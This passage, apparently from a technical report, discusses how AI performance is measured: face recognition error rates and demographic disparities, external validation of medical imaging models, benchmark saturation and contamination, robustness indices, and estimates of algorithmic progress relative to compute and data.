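The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, responded to the 2019 findings by pointing to absolute rates. Only four of the 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. This point is reasonable for a phone or a passport gate, which compares one face with one stored photograph. But a false match rate of 1% is more than 300 times the overall rate NIST uses to set its thresholds, and even a small rate can produce many false matches when a system searches a large gallery.

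If an algorithm compares a face with each of N gallery photographs separately, the chance of at least one false match is

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N,

where FMR is the false match rate. When the result is small, it is close to N × FMR. Consider two groups whose false match rates differ by a factor of 100.

| False match rate | 1 comparison | Gallery of 500 | Gallery of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
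| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 4.9% | 63% |

As the gallery grows, the ratio between the two groups' error rates falls from 100 to about 64, but the gap widens from a hundredth of a percentage point to 62 points. So neither the ratio nor the gap from a one-to-one test is enough to show how the groups' error rates will differ in a search system.

The number of people harmed also depends on who is in the gallery and whom the operator searches for. In a NIST example, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men, and no false matches between the sexes. If an operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't in the gallery, the system will falsely match about 180 women and 8 men, even though women are the minority in the gallery. This calculation doesn't apply to every product,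 because some algorithms keep their false alarm rate roughly constant as the gallery grows, which is why NIST tests searches separately.

### What the laboratory test leaves out

NIST (2020) warns that its low error rates come mostly from excellent photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Critics have called such images too ideal. NIST replies that differences in false matches appear even in good photographs, so a test doesn't need poor images to reveal them. This is convincing evidence that the disparities exist, but it doesn't show how large they are in practice. NIST acknowledges that poor images may increase or reduce the differences, depending on the algorithm. Very small, blurred faces can also cause extra false matches, because the software may rate two such images as similar.

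The test also can't cover operators' choices. Many operators use the supplier's recommended threshold, which may have been chosen using photographs of a different population. NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the most false alarms. This reduces false alarms in that group, but the system then misses more true matches in every group.

Many police searches use no similarity threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, so if the suspect isn't in the gallery, every face it returns is wrong. An investigator then has to reject them all, and people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. A false match rate measured at a strict threshold therefore helps little in estimating how often such searches lead to wrongful arrests.

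The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face recognition matches, as of March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was visibly not pregnant. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted customers the system had wrongly flagged. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years and noted that false-positive rates were higher in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

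Nine arrests can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many wrongful arrests went unrecorded. They do show that harm can depend on how police investigate as much as on the algorithm.

### Testing X-ray models at other hospitals

Hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and how staff label images, so moving a model from one hospital to another exposes it to a natural distribution shift. Researchers measure the effect by external validation, which means testing the model on data from a hospital that supplied none of its training images.

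*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | X-rays showing pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

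A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

The model could gain much of its first score by recognising the hospital. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital system did so correctly for more than 99.9% of X-rays. When Zech and colleagues equalised the pneumonia rates of the two training hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, which strongly suggests that the difference in rates had caused the drop.

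The size of the drop is uncertain because Indiana had only about 38 X-rays with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC there runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Models trained at only one of the two larger hospital systems did worse at the other, but showed no significant drop in Indiana. Testing a model at one external hospital is therefore not enough to show that it will work everywhere.

### Fairness at one hospital may not carry over

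In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that is fair at one site stays fair at others. They studied X-rays, skin images and eye images, including six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. Their models often relied on demographic shortcuts, using signs of a patient's race, sex or age to predict disease.

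Existing methods for correcting these shortcuts reduced the differences in error between groups on data like the training data. But the models with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on that data often lost their advantage on data from other sites. Models whose internal features carried less demographic information tended to be fairer at new sites. So a hospital that buys a model can't rely on the developer's fairness results and needs to measure error rates for its own patients. This is harder for small groups, for which the hospital may have only a few dozen cases.

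Regulators' records give limited evidence of what happens after authorisation. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised by November 2024, most of them for medical imaging. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls cover only problems that someone noticed and reported. If a model starts to miss more tumours in one group of patients after a hospital replaces its scanner, there may be no recall unless staff compare the model's answers with later diagnoses.

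### One central test and many separate studies

NIST runs every face recognition algorithm it tests on the same images under the same rules, so it can measure whether accuracy has improved and whether false matches are still more common in some groups than in others. Medical imaging has no equivalent test. Its studies use different hospitals, diseases, labels and groups, so if one study reports a drop of 0.12 in AUC and a later one reports a drop of 0.05, the smaller drop may not be due to better models.

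Part of the reason is that US agencies already hold millions of photographs labelled with people's identities, while medical scans are spread across hospitals, and doctors may disagree about what a scan shows. But separate studies can reveal what a central test might miss. Zech and colleagues traced the drop in Indiana to a difference between two hospitals, which a single pooled score would have hidden. A central medical test would therefore need to report results for each hospital separately, as NIST does for each group of people.

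## Building measures that stay comparable over the years

NIST keeps both its test photographs and the software it has tested, so it can tell whether face recognition has improved. Most of computer vision has no such record. Researchers publish scores in separate papers, under rules that change from year to year, and two well-known attempts to gather those scores in one place have ended.

### Two trackers that stopped

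In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, set out to track progress across all of AI to learn which kinds it would soon have to deal with in law, politics and technical safety. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) divided each subject into problems, metrics and measurements. A problem is a task, such as image classification. A metric is one way of measuring progress on that task, usually a score on a test dataset. A measurement is the score one system got on that metric at a given date.

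The vision part of the tracker had plenty of data, including the ImageNet results from 2010 to 2017 and scores on a test of questions about photographs. The safety part was mostly empty. It listed resistance to adversarial examples and robustness to new environments as problems but gave no metric for either. Pedestrian detection had five datasets and no scores. According to a comment in the code, results on those datasets are trade-offs between missed pedestrians and false alarms, and the team still had to choose a scale for them. Under fairness, the tracker marked two metrics as solved and linked to papers describing methods but recorded no error rates.

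Contributors to the tracker had to date each result by the first version of the paper that reported it. This rule was sensible, but the team admitted it hadn't checked whether roughly the first 100 entries followed it. Eckersley and Nasser wrote that they had very few people for a large task and hoped a coalition of organisations would take it on. The tracker has had no updates since 2017, and EFF keeps it online as a historical document.

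Papers with Code, a website launched in 2018, did a similar job on a much larger scale. It had about 1,500 leaderboards, according to Coursera. Its owner, Meta, shut it down in July 2025, and its address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026)). *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) describes the lost historical benchmark tables as not fully recoverable, while Coursera reports that the data remain public. Even a complete copy would include no results after 2025, and nobody would be correcting its mistakes.

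Hugging Face accepts results only for models that are publicly available on its site. This lets other people rerun the models but excludes many commercial ones. Niels Rogge, who works there, has been rebuilding the old leaderboards with AI agents that extract scores from papers, and he checks the results himself, which is the hard part. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes an automated leaderboard for another field and warns that the leaderboard may combine scores from incompatible test procedures. It adds that even people find it difficult to judge whether two results are compatible.

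Both projects collected scores that other people had measured. Such archives can't show how an old model would have scored on better images or under a stronger attack, which is the most important information for a long series.

### What makes old and new scores incomparable

A test stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all score about the same. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this saturation and measure it with an index. If s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models and n is the number of test items, then

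saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n].

R compares the spread of the top five scores with the noise expected in the difference between two of them. The index is close to 1 when the spread is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they call high.

The usual formula for noise divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. This matters a great deal for a test as large as ImageNet. If the top five models score between 90% and 91% on its 50,000 validation images, the index is 0.88, and ImageNet counts as highly saturated. Dividing by n instead makes the index practically 0, because the one-point gap is then more than five times the noise. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same switch,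 only 18% of their benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the order of the benchmarks changed little. The count of 29 is therefore much less certain than the ranking. Statistical precision also can't settle whether ImageNet is saturated, because some of the original labels are wrong.

Contamination, the presence of test images or near copies of them in the training data, can raise a model's score without improving the model. Models trained on web images have a similar problem even if every test photograph is new to them, because they have already been trained on the kinds of distortion that the test applies. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched the web collection LAION and easily found images with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and compression as ImageNet-C. Those distortions are unfamiliar to a network trained on clean ImageNet photographs, but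 a web-trained network may have already learned to handle them.

Li and colleagues therefore made a test with six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines. Modern models' scores had levelled off on ImageNet-C, but on the new test the scores of nine LAION-trained models had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other common tests of unfamiliar images. The team also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best participant.

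The wide spread comes partly from the design, since the team set the hardest level so that either people or one particular vision model could only guess. The distortions are also so artificial that a good score is weak evidence that a model can handle fog. But scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off, so a series based on it would now show little progress even if robustness were still improving.

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, reached a similar conclusion about tests that change the style of an image, for example from photographs to sketches. They trained CLIP further on ImageNet, tested it on 33 other datasets, and scored how unfamiliar each dataset was relative to ImageNet. CLIP did worse on more unfamiliar datasets, with a correlation of −0.76 between the score and performance. Most of that relationship seems to come from unfamiliar class names,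 because a score based on the images alone had a correlation of only −0.10.

In a second experiment, they tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet, a collection of clip art, infographics, paintings, photographs, sketches and quick drawings. Compared with a control model given the same extra training without the forgetting, average accuracy on the six DomainNet styles fell by about 9 points, from 51.3% to 42.2%. Accuracy on 33 other datasets fell by 4.2 points, so perhaps half of the DomainNet drop came from general damage to the model. The method also trained CLIP to treat DomainNet images like random noise, which isn't the same as never having seen them. The experiment supports the suspicion that CLIP's good scores on such tests depend on familiarity, but it doesn't show how much.

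Researchers can also raise scores by choosing the designs that do best on a public test. On ImageNet, this seems to have done little harm, since the most heavily tuned models lost no more accuracy than earlier ones when tested on Recht and colleagues' new photographs.

Correcting a benchmark's labels causes sudden jumps in measured accuracy. A ResNet-50 gets about 76% of ImageNet's validation images right under the original rule, which counts only one label per image as correct, but it got 84% on a sample of these images when Shankar and colleagues accepted any valid label. An accuracy series that switched rules partway through would show a gain of about eight points for the same network.

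If one edition of a series uses simple attacks and the next uses stronger ones, robustness can seem to drop sharply even when the models haven't changed. Hesse and colleagues measured the share of clean accuracy that 326 classifiers kept under attack. The average was about 20% under two simple attacks and about 4% under AutoAttack.

### A design that could last

Whoever runs the series should first choose perhaps a dozen reference models and save everything needed to run them. The set should include old and new networks, some with adversarial training and some trained on web images. Every edition tests all of them again. Because the models stay the same, any change in their scores must come from a change in the test. Eckersley and Nasser proposed a similar check for a yearly chatbot contest whose questions had to change each time. The organisers would put the new questions to the most successful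 entrants from earlier years.

Some test images should stay private and unchanged, and others should be new in each edition. A photograph taken after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy alone, since the private tests in their sample were about as saturated as the public ones. Their result is not a reason to publish the images, because only four of the 60 tests were private, and a private test also saturates when models really improve.

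New photographs may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the old and new tests have to overlap. The best model in Recht and colleagues' table scored 82.9% on the original ImageNet images and 72.2% on the new ones in ImageNetV2. If ImageNetV2 had replaced the original test without an overlap, the field's best score would have fallen below the 74.2% that VGG-19, a network from 2014, had achieved on the original images.

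Testers can translate scores between an old test and a new one if they run some of the same models on both. For example, they might run two reference models on both tests, but run a newer model only on the new test because the old images may be in its training data.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 70% | 58% |
| Reference B | 80% | 70% |
| Newer model | not run | 76% |

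On the logit scale, the line through the two reference models is

logit(old) = 1.03 × logit(new) + 0.52.

The newer model's 76% has a logit of 1.15, which corresponds to 1.70 on the old test, or about 85%. A real link between the tests needs many more reference models, spread over the whole range of scores. It also needs separate lines for different kinds of training data, because Shi and colleagues found that CLIP models and ImageNet models don't share one line.

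When someone publishes a stronger attack, testers should run it on the old models as well as the new ones. Suppose a 2025 model scored 60% under the attacks of its time but scores only 50% under the better attacks available in 2027. A 2027 model that scores 58% under those better attacks is 8 points more robust, even though 58% is lower than the older model's original score.

Old scores should remain on record, each with the version of the test that produced it. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for language models in Iraqi Arabic, is an example. After improving its testing software, the team reran every model and kept the earlier results, marked as superseded. It withdrew two results because their near-zero scores suggested a technical failure, but kept them visible. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends always citing a benchmark's version with its name, and planning from the start how to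 retire the test and archive its data.

Each comparison also needs an uncertainty interval, which is much narrower if testers keep the result for every image. Suppose two models each get about 80% of the same 10,000 images right. The newer model is right on 300 images that the older one gets wrong, and wrong on 200 that the older one gets right, so it leads by one point. Treating the two scores as independent gives a margin of error of 1.1 points, too wide to confirm the lead. But the models differ on only 500 images, and the margin based on those is 1.96 × √500 / 10,000, or 0.4 points.

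Linking scores from different versions of a test adds error. If each change of test adds a standard error of half a point and the errors are independent, four changes add a standard error of one point (0.5 × √4). That is a reason to change the test only when necessary.

Finally, every robustness or safety score should appear next to the clean accuracy of the same version of the model, measured in the same edition. Without that accuracy figure, nobody can calculate effective robustness or the capabilities correlation. Readers also couldn't tell if a developer had published the accuracy of one version and the robustness of another.

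### Putting every model on one scale

A newer method links many tests at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. If the slope is 1, a model with capability 1 scores 73.1% on a benchmark of difficulty 0 and 26.9% on one of difficulty 2.

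They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Most of the scores were for language models. Two models can be compared without being tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks they were tested on. The team therefore left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and the scale of the slopes is similarly arbitrary, so the team fixed one benchmark, the language test WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1.

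The resulting trend continues after individual tests saturate. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The method needs few resources and works well for tracking general ability, but it would be a poor way to track accuracy and robustness together.

This example uses two invented models and two tests, each with a slope of 1. The test on clean images has a difficulty of 0, and the test on attacked images has a difficulty of 2.

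| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Best-fitting capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 73.1% | 26.9% | 1.0 |
| Newer | 83.1% | 16.9% | 1.0 |

The newer model is 10 points more accurate and 10 points less robust than the older one. A capability of 1 gives the smallest total squared error for both models, so the scale shows no change. If the collection had 37 accuracy tests and one robustness test, the newer model would score clearly higher.

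Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't describe everything a model can do. Anthropic's models scored higher than the equation predicted on a coding test and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Comparing actual scores with predicted ones, as effective robustness does, would also reveal the weakness of the newer model in the table, which scores 16.9% under attack, 10 points below its predicted 26.9%. A series could publish these differences, or it could fit one scale to the tests of clean accuracy and another to each kind of robustness, which would allow their trends to differ.

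### Separate scores or one index

Hesse and colleagues measured nine qualities of each of their 326 classifiers. Besides accuracy and calibration error, these were robustness to attacks, to corruptions and to unfamiliar styles of image, class balance (how evenly a model performs across the 1,000 ImageNet classes), object focus (how little it relies on the background), shape bias (how far it relies on shape instead of texture) and the number of parameters. They then combined the nine into one number, the QUBA score:

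QUBA = Σ wᵢ(sᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

sᵢ is the model's score on quality i, μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that quality across the models, and wᵢ is its weight. Calibration error and size count negatively. A QUBA score of 1 means that a model is one standard deviation better than the mean, on a weighted average of the qualities.

QUBA suits a long series because its means and standard deviations stay fixed, so an old model's score, unlike its rank, doesn't change when new models arrive. The rankings also stayed stable when the team recalculated the means and standard deviations from random samples of 100 models, with an average correlation of 0.97.

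The weights are a matter of judgement. By default, the three kinds of robustness have a weight of one third each, object focus and shape bias one half each, and the other four qualities 1 each. A model's size therefore has as much influence as all its robustness scores together, so small size can offset poor robustness. That trade-off may be acceptable for a model used in a phone, but not for one used in a car.

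Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. The scores for the two invented models below are in standard deviations from the mean.

| Model | Accuracy | Robustness | Calibration | Index, equal weights | Index, robustness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Q | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

With equal weights, P is ahead. If robustness counts twice, P's index is (1.5 − 0.6 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.375 and Q's is (0.3 + 2.4 + 0) / 4 = 0.675, so Q is ahead. The leading real models were less sensitive to the choice of weights. When Hesse and colleagues doubled the weight of one group of qualities at a time, the top five changed little except when they emphasised class balance.

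Changing the attack had a far larger effect. When AutoAttack replaced the two simple attacks, five adversarially trained models took all of the top five places, and the leaders' clean accuracy fell from 85–88% to 73–77%. This happened because nearly every ordinary model failed under AutoAttack, which shrank the standard deviation of the robustness scores from 0.11 to 0.03. One of the new leaders kept 72% of its accuracy, about 23 standard deviations above the mean of 4%. Although resistance to attack has only an eighteenth of the total weight, it contributed about 1.26 of that model's QUBA score of 1.45. An index that behaves like this needs new weights whenever the attack changes, which makes it a different index.

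An index can also hide large changes in opposite directions. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 ordinary networks with versions trained using A1, a recipe with longer training and several newer techniques.

| Measure | Ordinary training | A1 training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 79% | 80% |
| Share of accuracy kept under simple attacks | 12% | 47% |
| Share kept under corruptions | 50% | 6% |
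| Share kept on unfamiliar styles | 52% | 31% |
| Share kept under AutoAttack | 3% | 5% |

The average of the three original robustness measures falls only from 38% to 28% because a 35-point rise in one measure partly offsets a 44-point fall in another, robustness to corruptions. Most of the rise did not reflect real robustness, since the A1 networks kept only 5% of their accuracy under AutoAttack. The fall is so steep that a second team should check it before anyone attributes it to the training recipe.

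A long series should permanently record each score separately and leave it to users to combine them into an index, which they can recalculate for past years whenever they change the weights. The best argument for an official index is that a developer with nine scores can advertise only the best one, and weights fixed and published in advance prevent that. Requiring every developer to publish all nine scores also prevents it, without hiding which quality changed.

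### Who could run the series, and what the law requires

The organisation would have to keep running after its founders lose interest. EFF's tracker depended on a few people, and Papers with Code depended on one company's priorities. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* concludes that science shouldn't depend on private companies or outside communities for its core infrastructure. A public standards institute such as NIST is the most obvious candidate, since NIST already runs repeated tests on private images. University groups could develop new attacks and tests for the institute to use, like those from the RobustBench team, and several libraries or archives could hold copies of the results.

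Commercial models would be the main difficulty. If a company offers a model only over the internet, testers have to send the company their private images, and they can't run the three AutoAttack methods that need full knowledge of the model. The company may also withdraw the model before the next edition. NIST avoids these problems in face recognition by requiring developers to hand over finished software. A general vision series would need the same rule or would have to mark the results for online models as unrepeatable.

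Reporting laws help only partly. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to tell the organisations using them what level of accuracy and robustness they tested for, but it doesn't prescribe a common test. Two suppliers of pedestrian detectors could both comply and still report figures that aren't comparable. The crash reports that US operators of driverless cars must file are also hard to compare, because most operators publish too little about mileage to calculate a crash rate.

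## Dividing past gains among compute, data and methods

A series of comparable scores can show that models have improved but not why. Developers have often increased compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), added training images and adopted new methods at the same time. To divide the gains among these changes, researchers need a rule for assigning shares, and they need to know or estimate how models would have scored with only some of the changes.

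### Why the credit depends on the order

A hypothetical model has a robust accuracy of 50%. Training it on more data raises this to 58%. Using a new loss function (the measure of error that training is designed to reduce) instead raises it to 54%. With both changes, the model reaches 60%.

| Order | Points credited to data | Points credited to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data first, then the loss | 8 | 2 |
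| The loss first, then data | 6 | 4 |
| Average of the two orders | 7 | 3 |

The two gains overlap, so whichever change comes second adds less, and neither order is more correct. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a factor's average contribution over every possible order. Here it is 7 points for data and 3 for the loss function. Shapley values always add up to the whole gain.

Averaging is a reasonable way to share credit, but the result doesn't predict the effect of any particular decision. Averaging credits the data with 7 points, though adding it to the original model gains 8 and removing it from the finished model loses 6.

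The values also depend on how one counts the factors. Suppose the new loss has two parts that have no effect unless they are used together. If each part counts as a separate factor, the three factors can be added in six orders. Data adds 8 in the four orders where it comes before the loss is complete and 6 in the other two. Its value is then (4 × 8 + 2 × 6) / 6 = 7.3, although no score has changed.

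Compute, data and methods can each be old or new, which makes eight combinations. The historical record usually contains only two of them, the old model with all three old and the new model with all three new. Researchers have to train models for the other six or estimate their scores with a formula.

### A formula for ImageNet progress

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used a formula. They collected 124 ImageNet models, at most three from any one paper, and recorded each model's top-1 accuracy P, its year, its training compute and its number of training images. They then fitted

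logit(P) = logit(σ(C) × σ(D)) + ε,

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute),

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data).

σ is again the inverse of the logit, and ε is random noise. Compute and data are measured as multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and 1.28 million images. The fitted values are α₁ = 0.889, α_year = 0.159, α_compute = 0.154, β₁ = 1.783, β_year = 0.019 and β_data = 0.063.

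For AlexNet, the year, compute and data terms are all zero. The predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%, close to the 63% that Erdil and Besiroglu give for the original network. Because the formula multiplies these two factors, a shortage of either compute or data limits the predicted accuracy. With 2012 methods and ImageNet's 1.28 million images, no amount of compute can raise it above 85.6%.

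The formula does not describe any method, so any improvement in later models at the same compute and number of images counts as a gain from methods. This includes gains from better network designs, but also from cleaner training images and settings that developers have tuned to the test.

Effective compute expresses these gains as compute. It is the amount an older method would need to match a newer method's result. In the formula, a doubling of compute adds α_compute × ln 2 to C and a year adds α_year, so better methods match a doubling of compute every

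ln 2 × α_compute / α_year years.

The fitted values imply that the compute efficiency of methods doubles about every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data, the average doubling time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40. With a doubling time of nine months, three years of better methods have the same effect as a 16-fold increase in compute. At the slow end of the interval, methods become about 1.4 times as efficient each year, and at the fast end about 10 times. The effect of newer methods on the number of images needed was too small to distinguish from zero.

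The formula can also estimate the missing combinations, such as a model with 2012 methods and a 2022 computing budget, which completes the set needed to calculate Shapley values. ViT-e in the table is a very large vision transformer.

| Change | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |

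Data explains none of the gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50 because the number of training images didn't grow. Across the 11 pairs of models that Erdil and Besiroglu compared, methods account for between 25% and 71% of the gain. Measuring gains on the logit scale instead of in percentage points changes the shares by less than three points. The paper gives the reduction in error from AlexNet to ResNet-50 as 23.7 points, but its other rows imply about 13.8. If the lower figure is right, the first two changes in the table were about equally large.

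In these estimates, methods account for most of the gains in the early years, and compute accounts for more later. The formula assumes that methods improve at a constant rate, so their share falls mainly because developers increased compute and data faster. The decline therefore doesn't show that researchers ran out of ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because they had too few models, most of them recent, to estimate a separate rate for each year. Even with this simplification, very different parameter values sometimes fitted the data almost equally well.

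### When better laboratories also use more compute

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied a similar formula to 231 language models and found that compute needs halved every 8.4 months (interval 4.5 to 14.3). The agreement with the vision result is less reassuring than it looks because both formulas assume that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year.

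*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines what happens when that assumption is false. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data or compute, the formula attributes some of the gains from their methods to those inputs and underestimates progress in methods. If good methods allow a laboratory to use less data or compute, the formula overestimates that progress.

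Whitfill simulated both cases using the actual years and dataset sizes from the language study. The true rate of progress was 45% a year. The formula gave 16.5% when the correlation between method quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests the error is large. In experiments that kept the method fixed, the exponent for how quickly a model's error falls with more data was about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the language study. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so using the lower value could overstate progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Nobody has made the same comparison for the 124 vision models, so the direction of any error in the nine-month figure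 is unknown.

### The answer depends on the target

A simpler approach is to fix a target accuracy and measure how much compute successive methods need to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained 15 popular open-source networks until they matched AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had used in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer hardware, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

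Even this result depends on how long AlexNet's developers trained it. They trained it for 90 passes through the images, but it had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the improvement would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

The choice of target can matter much more. Erdil and Besiroglu used their formula to calculate a halving time for several targets.

| Target top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
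|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months |
| 70% | 7.46 months |
| 80% | 6.71 months |
| 84% | 5.35 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

The last figure is so low because 2012 methods have a limit of 85.6%. According to the fitted values, a 2012 method trained on ImageNet alone would need about 100,000 times AlexNet's compute to reach 80% and about 450 million times to reach 84%, and it could never reach 88%. Newer methods raise the limit slightly, and near the limit a slight improvement replaces an enormous amount of compute. The 0.67-month figure therefore mostly reflects how close the target is to the limit, and quoting it as the pace of research would be misleading.

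Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. But Erdil and Besiroglu's own formula gives 7.7 months for a target of 60%, close to AlexNet's accuracy, so the target explains little of the difference between their estimate of 9 months and Hernandez and Brown's 16.

They also suggest that retraining old networks with modern software may hide some of the progress. But faster software mostly shortens the time each operation takes, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so it could affect only the compute figures that Erdil and Besiroglu estimated from training time. The two results don't conflict, since 16 months is well within the interval of 4 to 25 months.

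### Gains that grow with scale

The calculation of effective compute so far assumes that a better method is a fixed multiplier, saving the same share of compute in a small training run as in a huge one, but some methods help more at larger scales.

Suppose error is proportional to compute^−0.10 with an old method and compute^−0.12 with a new one, and the two are equally good at 1 unit of compute. To match the new method at C units, the old one needs C^1.2 units, so the new method is C^0.2 times as efficient. That is 10 times at 100,000 units and 100 times at 10 billion units. If compute grows tenfold every year, the measured gain grows by 58% a year even without any new methods.

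Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found this pattern in language models. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

They then extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 and estimated that methods had become 3,360 times as efficient since the LSTM. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. The exact share is uncertain because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

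Most of the other changes tested gave less than a twofold saving each, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that a model with all the tested changes would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM in small training runs, but the measured figure was 7.9.

The rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers in which only some parts of the network process each piece of text. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers, which is a growth rate of zero. An annual rate of improvement in methods therefore means little without a stated baseline.

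### Better data can look like better methods

Erdil and Besiroglu count training images but don't measure their quality, so their estimate of gains from methods includes gains from better images. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the two for small language models. They chose a representative training recipe and a public dataset for each of seven dates from 2019 to 2025, and trained a model with every combination of recipe and dataset. At their largest budget, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

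They conclude that gains from recipes and gains from data are mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. The compute savings overlap more than this suggests. Changing both together multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate savings would give 44 over the same period.

If the savings from better data and a better recipe are each measured from the 2019 recipe and dataset, better data gives a 12-fold saving when it comes first but only about 4-fold after the better recipe. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale attributes about 72% of the gain to data and 28% to recipes. The models were small, and Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large ones.

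### What may carry over to vision

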